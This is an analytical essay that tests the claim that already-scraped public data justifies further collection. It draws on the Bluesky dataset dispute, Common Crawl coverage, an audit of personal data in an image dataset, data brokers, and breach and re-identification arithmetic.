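# The "everything you post has already been scraped" argument: when earlier data collection does and does not justify more

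## What the argument claims and the terms needed to judge it

People who gather posts, photos or profiles from the open web are often criticised for not asking the people concerned. They commonly reply that others have already copied the material, sold it or combined it with other records, so one more copy changes nothing. Sociologists, hobbyists, a face-recognition company and some of the largest technology firms have used versions of this argument to defend academic research, police work, the training of AI models and other uses.

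A dispute on the social network Bluesky in November 2024 is typical. Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a file of one million Bluesky posts with the time and author of each. Hundreds of users replied angrily that he had taken their posts without permission, and Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* also recorded death threats. Within hours van Strien withdrew the file and apologised for an approach that "violated principles of transparency and consent". Other people then published files of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, as 404 Media reported in *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*. The maker of the largest file included in its description an imaginary conversation in which a user protests and the maker answers "Then don't post", adding that "just about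 anything on the internet stays on the internet nowadays".

Real objectors got much the same answer as that imaginary one. In *If it's public data*, the blogger McBride asked of the angry Bluesky users, "Where do they think the data has been coming from?"

### The basic terms

Scraping is the automated copying of website content into a collector's own store. A crawler is the program that does this, by following links from page to page and copying what it finds. Crawlers date from the early 1990s, and search engines were among the first to use them. In *The Great Scrape*, the legal scholars Solove and Hartzog argue that the moral question depends largely on cost. They argue that anyone can copy a profile by hand, but a crawler can cheaply copy and keep millions. Much scraping is useful. In a June 2026 post on the technology blog Techdirt, Tori Noble lists journalism, security research, investigations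 of discrimination, web archives and price comparison among the things that rely on it.

A website's owner can object through robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers should stay out or which pages they should not visit. The file cannot block a crawler. The lawyer and writer Butterick, in *AI scraping & "publicly available web data"*, calls it "merely a statement of preference" and points out that every AI crawler identifies itself differently, so an owner who wants to refuse them all must keep adding to the list. In a statement quoted in *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, Bluesky said during the November dispute that outside firms could copy posts from its network just as they could crawl websites in spite of robots.txt, and that it wanted to find a way for users to signal whether they consent.

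404 Media reported that van Strien took the posts from Bluesky's "firehose", a live feed of activity on the network that outside developers can read. Users called this scraping, though strictly speaking he did not scrape web pages. The difference hardly matters for the argument, since either way somebody copied public posts in bulk and kept them.

A data broker is a company that gathers and sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Brokers aggregate data, which means they combine scattered facts about a person into one record that reveals more than each fact alone. Axios' *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* describes records that sat in a courthouse or clerk's office until officials digitised them and brokers merged them. Merging records requires linkage, which means matching the entries that concern the same person. Academics also link records. From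 2006, a team of sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles downloaded the Facebook profiles of almost an entire class of 1,640 first-year students, as Zimmer (2010) recounts in *But the data is already public*. They then joined the profiles to the university's housing records to "connect Internet space to real space".

### The argument, premise by premise

The copying, sale or combination that others have already carried out is the earlier collection. The further copying that someone now proposes is the new collection. Added harm is the difference in harm or risk between a world with the new collection and one without it. In these terms the argument runs:

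1. Other people have already copied, sold or combined this material.
2. Given that earlier collection, the new collection adds no harm.
3. A collection that adds no harm is permissible.
4. So the new collection is permissible.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and "this" refers to the particular posts in a proposed dataset. Collectors usually support the premise with remarks about the web in general. AI companies have copied a great many public posts, but that does not establish that any of them holds those particular posts.

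Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because it also matters who holds the earlier copy and what they can do with it. Van Strien's file listed an account identifier beside each post, and he published a tool for looking users up by identifier. Even if an AI company already held the same million posts on its own servers, a person who wanted to harass someone who wrote one of the posts could do nothing with the company's copy, but could search van Strien's in seconds.

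Premise 3 is a moral claim, and many objectors reject it without disputing the facts. Van Strien's apology expressed regret for a failure of transparency and consent and did not mention harm. Anyone who shares that regret can accept premises 1 and 2 and still deny the conclusion. Critics of the industry sometimes assert premise 1 as firmly as collectors do. A commentator for GZERO Media thinks it "safe to say" that anything people have posted publicly is in the training data of at least one AI model, and calls the whole process a "historic land grab".

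### "It is public" and "it has already been collected"

People often conflate these two replies, but either can be true while the other is false. The first is that anyone can access the material without special permission. The second concerns what other people did with it.

Bluesky posts were public as soon as users sent them, but when van Strien published his file, 404 Media knew of no earlier open dataset that showed who had written what. Researchers had already used 235 million Bluesky posts in a study of disinformation, though they had anonymised the data and told users how to ask for removal. Anyone who says that data "has already been collected" should therefore be ready to say who collected it and in what form.

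The housing records in the Facebook study are the reverse case. The sociologists obtained them from the university, which had collected them, so at least two parties held the records by 2008, but they had never been public.

The two replies also support different conclusions. The fact that a post is public is some evidence of what its author was willing to let others see, though weaker evidence than it appears. Butterick notes that much of what a crawler can reach was never put there by its author, such as the pirated copies of his own book. Ed Newton-Rex, a former developer of AI audio systems, told Axios that companies which call their training data "publicly available" are saying little more than that they did not hack into anything. Earlier collection of a post is evidence of how much another copy could change, but not of what the author wanted, since people can also collect data by stealing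 it.

### Four forms of the argument

The numbered version is the most careful one. In practice people reach the same conclusion by several routes, and the routes need different premises.

One form of the argument is that another copy adds no harm. The sociologists released their Facebook data in September 2008 with the names removed, and within days outsiders were working out which university it came from. Jason Kaufman, who led the project, responded to critics by asking what hackers could want with the file. "Couldn't they do this just as easily via Facebook itself?" he wrote, adding that it held "almost no information that isn't on Facebook". Kaufman was right to compare a world with the file to a world without it. It is less clear that the comparison supports him, because the file included housing records that weren't on Facebook and preserved profiles as they stood in 2006, which students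 could since have changed or deleted. The team took the dataset offline within about two weeks of its release, and it was still unavailable a year later, according to Zimmer.

A second defence is that people know about the copying and, by posting anyway, accept it. When the social network X began using its members' posts by default to train its AI model Grok, in July 2024, the technologist Dare Obasanjo wrote that he found the outrage about public posts confusing. He said that anything people had ever put on the public internet "has been used to train AI", and that whatever they posted now would be too. Tsai (2024) quoted the remark in *Social Media AI Training* and agreed with it, contrasting public posts with files on services such as Slack and Zoom, where users had expected privacy. One reader replied that had he known companies would make money from his posts, he might not have written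 them, or might have locked his account. This defence treats the earlier collection as a warning, so it can apply even to posts that were not part of that collection, but it is harder to apply to posts written before the warning was widely known.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gave a more sweeping version of the argument at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024. Asked whether AI companies had in effect stolen the world's intellectual property, he said that a "social contract" had governed content on the open web since the 1990s: "Anyone can copy it, recreate with it, reproduce with it." SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman describes content on the open web* (2024) also reports that he made an exception, a "gray area" for the courts, where a publisher has told crawlers to stay away except to index its pages for search. HotHardware's *Microsoft AI Chief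 Says It's OK To Scrape And Steal Content* has a longer transcript, in which the interviewer presses him on this and he shifts from what the public accepts to what competitors do, answering that some people had taken that content too, and "I don't know who hasn't".

Meta has openly defended its AI training by pointing to competitors, arguing that it would be unfair to stop Meta from doing what others have done. In June 2024 the company was preparing to train its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adult Europeans. Fratta (2024), in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, defended the plan by citing Google and OpenAI, which had already trained on data from Europeans. Days later the Irish regulator asked for a delay. Meta returned to the plan in April 2025 with nearly the same words, "We're following the example set by others including Google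 and OpenAI", in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). This defence doesn't depend on whether the earlier collectors took the same posts. It concerns equal treatment between companies, which regulators could also achieve by stopping all of them. In both statements, Meta also argues separately that people chose to make the posts public and could opt out through a form.

Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, has made a similar comparison. By February 2020 it had gathered more than three billion photos from news sites, social media and elsewhere, and several large platforms had demanded that it stop. When asked on PBS's *Clearview AI CEO Defends Facial Recognition Software* (2020) what those demands meant for the collection, its founder Hoan Ton-That replied, "So we're a search engine, just like Google." He also said the photos were "in the public domain", a copyright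 term for works that anyone may use freely, though he had shown only that anyone could reach them. Biometric Update reported that a Google representative called the comparison "inaccurate" because website owners decide whether their pages appear in search results. Solove and Hartzog add that most sites want search engines to find them and gain visitors from it, whereas scraping for other purposes brings them little or nothing.

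In its last form, the argument is that protest is pointless. McBride ends his post on the Bluesky dispute by predicting that someone will use any public post to train an AI model, and advises readers to "Get used to it." He had reason to say this, because he had found no tool that would reliably keep crawlers off his own blog. The Bluesky episode partly supports him, since larger files replaced the one that van Strien withdrew, but protest did quickly persuade van Strien to withdraw it. McBride's advice is meant for people who object, and a collector who repeats it hasn't addressed whether the collecting is right.

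Most speakers combine forms of the argument. They may say "Then don't post," which appeals to acceptance, and add that everything stays on the internet, which appeals to futility. Anyone judging such a reply has to assess the two appeals separately, because evidence for one may not support the other.

### What would make the argument succeed

The numbered argument works only if three assumptions hold. First, the earlier copies contain the same material about the same people. Second, those who might misuse the new copy can already get an earlier one about as easily, in a form that is about as easy to search, and will still be able to after people delete their posts. Third, a collection is permissible if it adds no harm, which implies that taking someone's posts without asking, or after they have refused, is not wrong in itself.

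The other forms of the argument depend on different conditions. The appeal to acceptance works only if people knew about this kind of use when they posted and had a reasonable alternative to posting. The fairness complaint works only if the cases are alike and the earlier collectors were entitled to do what they did. If they were not, their conduct doesn't entitle anyone else to do the same. Anyone who claims that objecting is pointless must show that refusal protects nothing, including future posts.

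The collection must also be lawful, because harmless collection can still be illegal. Neil Brown, an internet lawyer, told 404 Media that in his opinion personal data is not "fair game" under the EU's data protection law once its owner has made it public, although some people believe it is.

Some cases come close to meeting these conditions. A linguist might download a file of posts that anyone can already download in the same form, study the spelling, publish only totals and then delete the copy. It is hard to see how this adds to anyone's risk, although the question of consent remains. By contrast, the first person to gather the same posts from a million separate pages into one searchable file, with the authors' names attached, may give harassers a file to search that did not exist before, even though every post was already public and crawlers may have copied most of them.

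## Check what has been collected and who sells it

In conversation, people often broaden the argument's factual premise to "everything has been scraped". Nobody can check that claim, because there is no list of everything on the web or of everyone who has copied it. Narrower questions are easier to answer, such as whether a particular page is in a particular archive, what a published dataset contains, and what kinds of facts about people are for sale.

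Two industries did most of the earlier collection that people have in mind. AI developers and the archives that supply them copy pages in bulk, mostly without caring who wrote them. Data brokers start with a person and gather facts about that person, many of which were never on a web page.

### From a web page to an AI model

Suppose a graphic designer looking for work puts an image of her résumé on her website, with her name in the caption. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a page can end up in an AI model. A crawler copies the page into a web archive, someone cleans part of the archive to make a dataset, and a developer trains a model on that dataset. The page can be left out at any of these steps.

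A crawler first has to find the designer's site. The best-known public archive belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them for free. Its crawler, CCBot, discovers far more addresses than it can visit, so it ranks them. Common Crawl says the ranking depends on harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to the well-linked core of the web, and on PageRank, which scores a site higher when important sites link to it. A newspaper scores well on both, but CCBot may not visit the designer's site for a long time, since perhaps only a few friends link to it.

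If CCBot visits the page, it stores the text, including her caption and the address of the image. Anyone who wants the picture for a dataset usually has to download it separately from her site.

Developers then filter the archive heavily, and some use only a small part of it. Google built C4, a widely used text dataset, from a single Common Crawl snapshot in 2019. A page that CCBot did not fetch for that snapshot is not in C4, even if the archive has copies from other months.

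Training is the hardest step to check from outside because, as Hong and colleagues note, companies often do not disclose what they trained on. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, also came from Common Crawl. These figures make it likely that a prominent public page has helped to train at least one model. Researchers have extracted memorised personal details from ChatGPT, but unlike with an archive, nobody can search a trained model for a name and rely on finding the original page.

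### How much of the web Common Crawl holds

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, with about 0.7 billion addresses that were new to the archive. Common Crawl's home page gives a total of more than 300 billion pages. If August is typical, its crawler had already visited about two-thirds of each month's addresses, so the total must count many pages several times. The home page also advertises three to five billion new pages a month, but according to Common Crawl's blog, the largest crawl from July 2025 to August 2026 had 2.61 billion pages, including pages collected before.

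The share of the web this represents is much harder to estimate. Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list. Henry Thompson, of the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", with a smiley. He explained that servers now generate most pages on request and vary them by factors such as the visitor's country and cookies, so the number of possible pages has no limit. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, replied that CCBot takes a monthly sample that is "by no means comprehensive".

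An endless supply of machine-generated pages doesn't matter much to someone asking about a post. It is more useful to know how much a crawler catches of a limited part of the web, and Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, found a way to estimate this by comparing repeated crawls. Let *c* be the share of the available pages that each crawl catches, and let *α* be the share of pages that survive from one year to the next. Of the pages in one crawl, a share *α*ᵗ still exist after *t* years, and a later crawl catches a share *c* of those. The expected overlap between the two crawls is therefore:

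overlap after *t* years = *c* × *α*ᵗ

As the gap between crawls shrinks to zero, the overlap approaches *c*, so the researchers could estimate coverage without knowing how many pages there were. They applied the method to 15 crawls of the websites of about 150 German universities, made between 2013 and 2021, and found that *c* was about 0.46 and *α* about 0.73. This means each crawl caught less than half of the pages within its reach, and new pages replaced about 27% of the existing ones every year. By the formula, two crawls a year apart would share only about a third of their pages.

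These figures are not an estimate for Common Crawl. The university crawler was designed to stop after about 100 million records, and the method assumes that a crawl is roughly a random draw, although real crawlers favour well-linked pages. The 15 crawls together also hold more than any one of them, since one may include pages that another missed. Still, even though universities want people to find their websites, a crawler devoted to those sites missed more than half the pages on each round.

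### How to look up a page

Common Crawl runs a free search page, the Index Server, and recommends it to website owners as a quick check (Common Crawl, 2026). The user chooses a crawl, enters the address of a page or a whole domain, and sees which pages CCBot captured. If the designer finds her résumé page there, she knows the archive holds it and anyone can download it.

If she finds nothing, the result is less conclusive. Common Crawl (2026) explains in *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* that CCBot returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, so a page may be missing from this month's crawl but present in one from three years ago. She should search several years' crawls, and search for her whole domain, not only the exact address. In an article for Search Engine Journal, the site owner Suganthan Mohanadasan described finding one of his articles in only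 one of the last 12 crawls, under an address that included the tracking code from a newsletter link.

Common Crawl also hides some pages from the index after removal requests but leaves the archive files unchanged. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, writes that a "no captures" result reflects how the index works, "not what is stored internally". The index covers only Common Crawl. Google, OpenAI and others run their own crawlers and offer no public index of what they keep for training.

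### What an audit found in one image dataset

The best evidence about ordinary people's material in a training dataset comes from Hong and colleagues' audit of DataComp CommonPool. Researchers released this collection of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text in April 2023. Its makers took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, then removed duplicates and images that software flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable.

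CommonPool is a table of addresses, captions and technical details for pictures. It does not include the pictures themselves, but it comes with a program that fetches each one from the site where it was found. Anyone who uses the dataset therefore scrapes the web again. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. That figure is for downloads, not people, and it does not show how many users took the full set. The makers intended CommonPool for research, but its licence allows commercial use.

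In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. To find résumés, they used software to extract text from the images and searched it for terms such as "resume" and "cover letter". This flagged 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers inspected these and kept the 805 that showed a legible and apparently genuine document. They then searched for the people online and counted the 168 résumés for which a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar source had the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year. Scaling up to the full dataset gives an estimate of about 168,000 résumés, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The often-quoted "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that range.

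Most of the 168 documents gave contact details, and 112 gave a physical address. Some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children. The most common sources were Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare servers. The researchers could not always tell whether the person had uploaded the résumé there or somebody else had copied it.

The audit also tested how well CommonPool protects faces. Its download program blurs any face that a detection tool has marked, unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues ran a second tool, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It marked faces in 1,445 images where the first tool had marked none. The researchers checked these by eye and found that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, between 100 and 119 million images in CommonPool show people whose faces the program doesn't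 blur.

The confidence intervals account for sampling error, but not for what the methods missed. The text searches concentrated on English, the audit excluded résumés whose owners had no public profile, and both face detectors may have missed the same faces, so the true totals are probably higher. On the other hand, the audit counted images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Most of the missed faces were also under 400 square pixels, or about 20 pixels by 20. A stranger could not identify many of these people from the face alone, though 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

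The audit proves that CommonPool contains private details of real people, but we can't tell from it what share of the résumés on the web are in the dataset. If CommonPool contains 168,000 résumés, they make up about one in 76,000 of its images, but nobody knows how many résumés CCBot never reached.

The download date also matters. Every link worked in March 2023, but two years later 21.4% of the sampled links failed, some perhaps because of the researchers' own connection. The most common cause was a dead link, and in 19% of the failures the website refused access. Some of the refused pictures opened normally in a browser, so those sites had probably blocked the download program. People who downloaded the dataset in 2023 may still have the pictures behind the failed links, but a new user gets only the captions and the links.

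### What is usually missing

The clearest gap is anything behind a login. Skrenta writes that CCBot does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls, which excludes private accounts, closed groups and whatever a social network shows only to members. The network itself has all of this and may use some of it, as Meta does with public posts, but that is not evidence that outsiders have it.

Recent posts are missing as well. CCBot made its August 2026 crawl between 7 and 20 August, so that crawl cannot contain a page that went online on the 21st, and CommonPool contains nothing from after 2022. Live feeds such as Bluesky's firehose are an exception, because anyone connected to one receives new posts within moments.

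Small sites are covered less completely than large ones. Mohanadasan found 42 of his website's 97 pages in the July crawl. Coverage also varies by language. Burns (2026) reports in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that roughly 41% of the latest crawl is in English, and Skrenta told the mailing list that Common Crawl would like better coverage of under-represented languages.

About 492,000 sites name CCBot in robots.txt, and roughly 95% of those block it, according to the marketing agency Relevant Audience's *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*. Other sites block crawlers without their owners having decided to, because Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. CCBot also does not run JavaScript, the code many sites use to assemble pages in the visitor's browser, so it may save a page with little or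 no content. A site that blocks CCBot today could still be well represented in older datasets, because a block has no effect on copies from earlier years. A crawler that ignores robots.txt may also still get in.

### How a data broker builds a file

A page's absence from every web archive tells its author almost nothing about what data brokers have. Most of their material comes from elsewhere.

In December 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered nine data brokers to explain their business. Pfeifle names all nine in *FTC Calls for Legislative Action to Regulate Data Brokers*, including the marketing company Acxiom and the people-search site Intelius. In its report, the agency found a "fundamental lack of transparency", with companies obtaining and sharing information mostly without people's knowledge (FTC, 2014). According to a summary by the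 Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, one broker held over 700 billion pieces of data, another added three billion records a month, and a third had 3,000 data segments for nearly every US consumer. A segment is a category that advertisers can buy, such as people who seem likely to move house.

The trade works much the same way today. A broker first buys or gathers data. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) lists public records, phone locations and the tracking of people across websites and apps among the sources. Shops sell purchase histories, which they can attach to a name when the customer uses a loyalty card. Brokers also get data from one another, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of the FTC report. Some brokers scrape websites or buy material from companies that do.

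The second step is to match the records. A shop's loyalty list and an app's user list may contain the same email address, so the broker can join the two entries. If the app also reports the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognise the device, the broker can add location data from other apps that report the same number. When records share no identifier, the broker can compare names, postcodes and dates of birth and accept a likely match, which is sometimes wrong.

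California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, gives an invented but realistic example in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). A business puts its code into other companies' apps and a tracking cookie on other companies' websites. It records where people go, which requires only that they carry a phone. It then works out which shops are within 500 feet of them and sells those shops lists of names and contact details. It also sells data to a start-up that is building a chatbot.

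Next, the broker infers things that no source recorded. In 2024 it emerged that General Motors had sold its customers' driving data to two brokers without their consent. Gueorguieva and colleagues recount that the brokers turned the data into risk scores for car insurers, and that some drivers then paid more or could not get insurance. According to CalPrivacy (2026), which fined SalesIntel $36,400 for registering late, the company offers more than 200 million professional contacts along with guesses about people's career changes. SalesIntel also sells a service that shows businesses which potential customers have visited their websites.

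Finally, the broker sells the file, or lists of people who share some trait. Buyers include advertisers, insurers, lenders, charities, investigators and AI companies. Baird Holm's *California Brings New Enforcement Actions Against Data Brokers* describes how Datamasters bought and resold lists of millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions. The company also offered lists by perceived race, political views, grocery purchases and banking activity. Prices can be low. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite the sale, for $160, of a week of data on visits to a Planned Parenthood clinic, which offers contraception and abortions. The same team's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 32 brokers in California's current registry that sell to developers of generative AI.

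That registry is the best public source on the size of the trade. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) reported that the registry listed 522 brokers in 2025 and about 570 by May 2026. The state's new deletion platform now sends requests to more than 600. The real number is probably higher. Michael Macko, CalPrivacy's head of enforcement, told a May board meeting that he was "not convinced" every broker had registered, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026). The entries also depend on what brokers choose to report, and CalPrivacy has caught several giving false information.

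### Facts the person never posted

A broker's file on the designer might contain her name and her job, which she published herself. It might also contain her home address from a property record, two years of pharmacy purchases, her phone's overnight locations, and a guess at her income. She posted none of these, may not know that some exist, and could not have kept them out of the file by staying off social media.

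No published figure shows what share of a typical file comes from the person's own posts. The disclosures that CalPrivacy lists cover the types of data a broker holds and some of its buyers, but not the source of each item. Indirect evidence suggests the share is often small. The FTC found brokers with data on nearly every US consumer, and many of those people must post little or nothing. People also rarely publish precise location data about themselves, but about 110 of the brokers in the 2026 registry gather it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026).

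Some brokers do sell posts. Brandwatch and Meltwater, which monitor social media for companies, are both in the registry. But a collector who defends copying someone's posts by saying that brokers "already have everything about you" is usually talking about other kinds of data. Evidence that a company knows where the designer shops does not show that anyone has copied her posts.

### Governments as customers

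US intelligence agencies have also justified acquiring data on the grounds that it is already for sale. In January 2022, a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence finished a report on "commercially available information", the agencies' term for data that the general public can buy. The government declassified the report in June 2023. The panel said that the agencies counted such data as publicly available, so they could generally acquire it under lighter rules than those for surveillance. The reasoning, which resembles that of the dataset builders, is that an agency takes nothing private when it buys data that anyone can buy.

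The panel doubted that this still made sense. It pointed out in its report that the data on sale now covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information an agency could once get only by targeting a particular person. The government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but phones had much the same effect, and the records were for sale.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the decision required a warrant for buying location data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop such purchases without a court order, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National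 Intelligence issued a common policy for the intelligence agencies. The policy added safeguards for sensitive data but still allowed the agencies to buy it.

Sales to the government have continued. Since 2026, California has required brokers to disclose whether they sold or shared data with federal agencies in the previous year. Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) lists the Trump administration among the buyers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, examined the 33 brokers that had reported dealings with organisations in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The list accompanying *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) shows that 13 of them also reported selling to or sharing data with the federal government. Two of the 13, Brandwatch and Meltwater, also named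 law enforcement and AI developers.

These reports call for some caution. Seven of the 33 later told EPIC that they had no such foreign dealings and had filled in the form wrongly, though none of the seven is among the 13. The registry also doesn't show which data went to which agency. Several of the 13, such as Moody's and PitchBook, are best known for business and financial information, so what they sold to the government may not have been files on private individuals.

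Almost anyone with $160 could have bought the clinic data, but a private buyer cannot compare it with tax, immigration or police records, or arrest the people in it. Agencies that rely on the existence of the market also help fund it.

### When the factual claim holds

Collectors are right that old public posts have often been copied already. If someone put a page on a popular public website years ago, several organisations probably have copies, and at least one AI company has probably trained on it. Strangers can also buy a great deal of information about almost any American adult.

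Even so, "everything" overstates what has been collected. The claim is weakest for a recent post, a page on a little-known site, or a comment that only members of a network can see. "Already collected" also covers very different things, such as a copy in a public archive, a link that no longer works, training data that a company shares with nobody, and a broker's guess about someone's income. Few of these let a stranger see the post itself.

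A collector who wants to rely on the claim can test it. For a proposed dataset of a million posts, the collector could draw 400 at random and look for each one in the public archives and datasets that supposedly contain them. This would estimate the share already collected to within about five percentage points. If the collector finds only 30% of the posts, the argument does not apply to most of the people in the dataset.

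## Work out what one more collection adds

Suppose the collector runs that test and finds nearly every post in a public archive. It is still only a guess that another copy adds no harm. Added harm is a quantity, and for each kind of misuse, such as stalking or fraud, it has the same form:

added harm = (chance of misuse with the new collection − chance without it) × severity of the misuse

Nobody can fill in these numbers exactly, but rough estimates can show whether the difference is close to zero. A new collection can increase it in five ways:

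- another organisation or person now holds the data and may leak it
- the collection contains facts that earlier ones lacked
- it connects facts that earlier collections held separately
- it is more up to date
- somebody uses the data for a purpose that earlier holders did not have

Collectors who speak of "one more copy" usually have only the extra holder in mind, which is also where the arithmetic favours them most.

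### Another holder who may leak

Suppose 50 organisations hold the same file, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, regardless of whether the others are breached. The chance that all 50 avoid a breach that year is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, so the chance of at least one breach is 63.6%. A 51st holder raises that chance only if it is breached when the other 50 are not, so it adds 2% of 36.4%, or about 0.7 percentage points.

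| Organisations that already hold the file | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Points that one more holder adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 0.3 |

This point does favor the collectors' argument, and more strongly over longer periods. Over ten years, at least one of the 50 holders is almost certain to suffer a breach, and a 51st holder raises that probability by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. If the only concern is whether the file leaks at least once, and its contents stay equally sensitive, a late copy adds almost no risk.

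The added risk depends heavily on whether the copies can leak independently, though. Suppose the 50 copies sit with only five hosting companies, and a breach at any of the five exposes every copy there. The yearly chance of a leak is then 9.6%, and a new holder with its own server adds 1.8 points, nearly as much as the first holder did. If the new holder rents space from one of the same five companies, it may add no risk. A collector should therefore work out how many separate ways the file could leak before relying on a count of earlier holders.

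Earlier copies may also share a source. Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an older dataset of five billion images and captions, because both come from Common Crawl. A page that Common Crawl never visited is probably missing from both, so two large datasets are weaker evidence than they seem that a given page was already collected.

The calculation also uses the same 2% chance of a breach for every holder. A hobbyist who keeps the file on an unprotected server might have a 20% chance, and would add 7.3 percentage points to the overall risk even if 50 careful companies already had the file. Publishing the file amounts to a 100% chance of a breach, and would add 36.4 points.

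Finally, measuring risk as the chance of "at least one breach" assumes that a second leak does no harm. That is reasonable if the first leak put the file where anyone could find it. But if each leak reaches different people, the expected number of leaks matters more, and it rises by 0.02 a year with every new holder, however many there already are. Under the original assumptions, 0.7 points is therefore a low estimate of what the 51st holder adds, and 2 points is a high one. For a file of a million people, even the low estimate means an average of about 7,300 people a year whose data would otherwise have stayed safe.

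### The fact that arrives last

Each extra copy of the same data adds less, but a new fact about someone can matter more when other facts about them have already been collected. Suppose someone wants to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account, and earlier collections have revealed that person's postal area and sex. The United States has about 340 million people and 42,000 postal areas, so an average area has some 8,100 residents. Knowing the person's sex halves that to about 4,050, which is still far too many to identify them.

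A new collection then picks up a post in which the author mentions turning 40 that day. People's birth dates are spread over about 29,200 days (365 days in each of 80 years). Dividing 4,050 by 29,200 gives 0.14, roughly the number of other residents expected to share all three facts. Most likely no one else does, so anyone with a list of local residents and their birth dates can identify the account's owner.

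On its own, the birth date would have revealed very little, since about 11,600 Americans share it. It identifies the author only because earlier collections had supplied the postal area and sex. In this case, the earlier collections make the new one harmful, contrary to the "no added harm" premise. The order doesn't matter, because if the birth date and sex had come out first, the postal area would have completed the identification.

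Solove, who co-wrote *The Great Scrape*, named this result of combining facts the aggregation effect. A new dataset can have this effect without containing any new facts. If one file lists pseudonymous posts and another lists names and employers, a column that matches their entries is enough to link the posts to named people and their employers.

### How often a few facts identify someone

The calculation above has a more exact form. Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen person has a particular combination of facts, and let *n* be the size of the population. If people's characteristics are independent of each other's, the chance that someone with the combination is the only one is:

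chance of being unique = (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance *p* that a random person shares someone's postal area, sex and birth date is about 1 in 2.45 billion. In a population *n* of 340 million, the chance that nobody else shares all three is 87%.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used summary data from the 1990 census to estimate that 216 million of 248 million Americans, coincidentally also 87%, probably had a unique combination of the same three facts. Sweeney had bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, and it gave each voter's name, address, postal area, sex and birth date. Many states also shared hospital records that omitted names but kept the same three facts, so anyone with both files could connect diagnoses to named people.

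The rough calculation assumes that people are spread evenly over the country, so the match between the two figures is no confirmation. Hayes (2014) gets 87% from a similar calculation in *American Scientist*, but calls it crude because people are harder to single out in populous areas. In a postal area of 30,000 people, for instance, the chance of being unique falls to about 60%.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate and got lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63.3% for 2000. He could not explain the gap, because Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about her methods. In his 2000 figures, the share of people who are unique falls from 63.3% to 4.2% if a dataset gives only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2% if it gives only the year. A collector who keeps "1986" and drops the day and month removes most of this risk,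 though other facts in the file may raise it again.

To put a name to a unique record, an attacker also needs a second list with names on it. Sweeney tested this on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their DNA data and other details online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the volunteers had given their postal area, birth date and sex, and that Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

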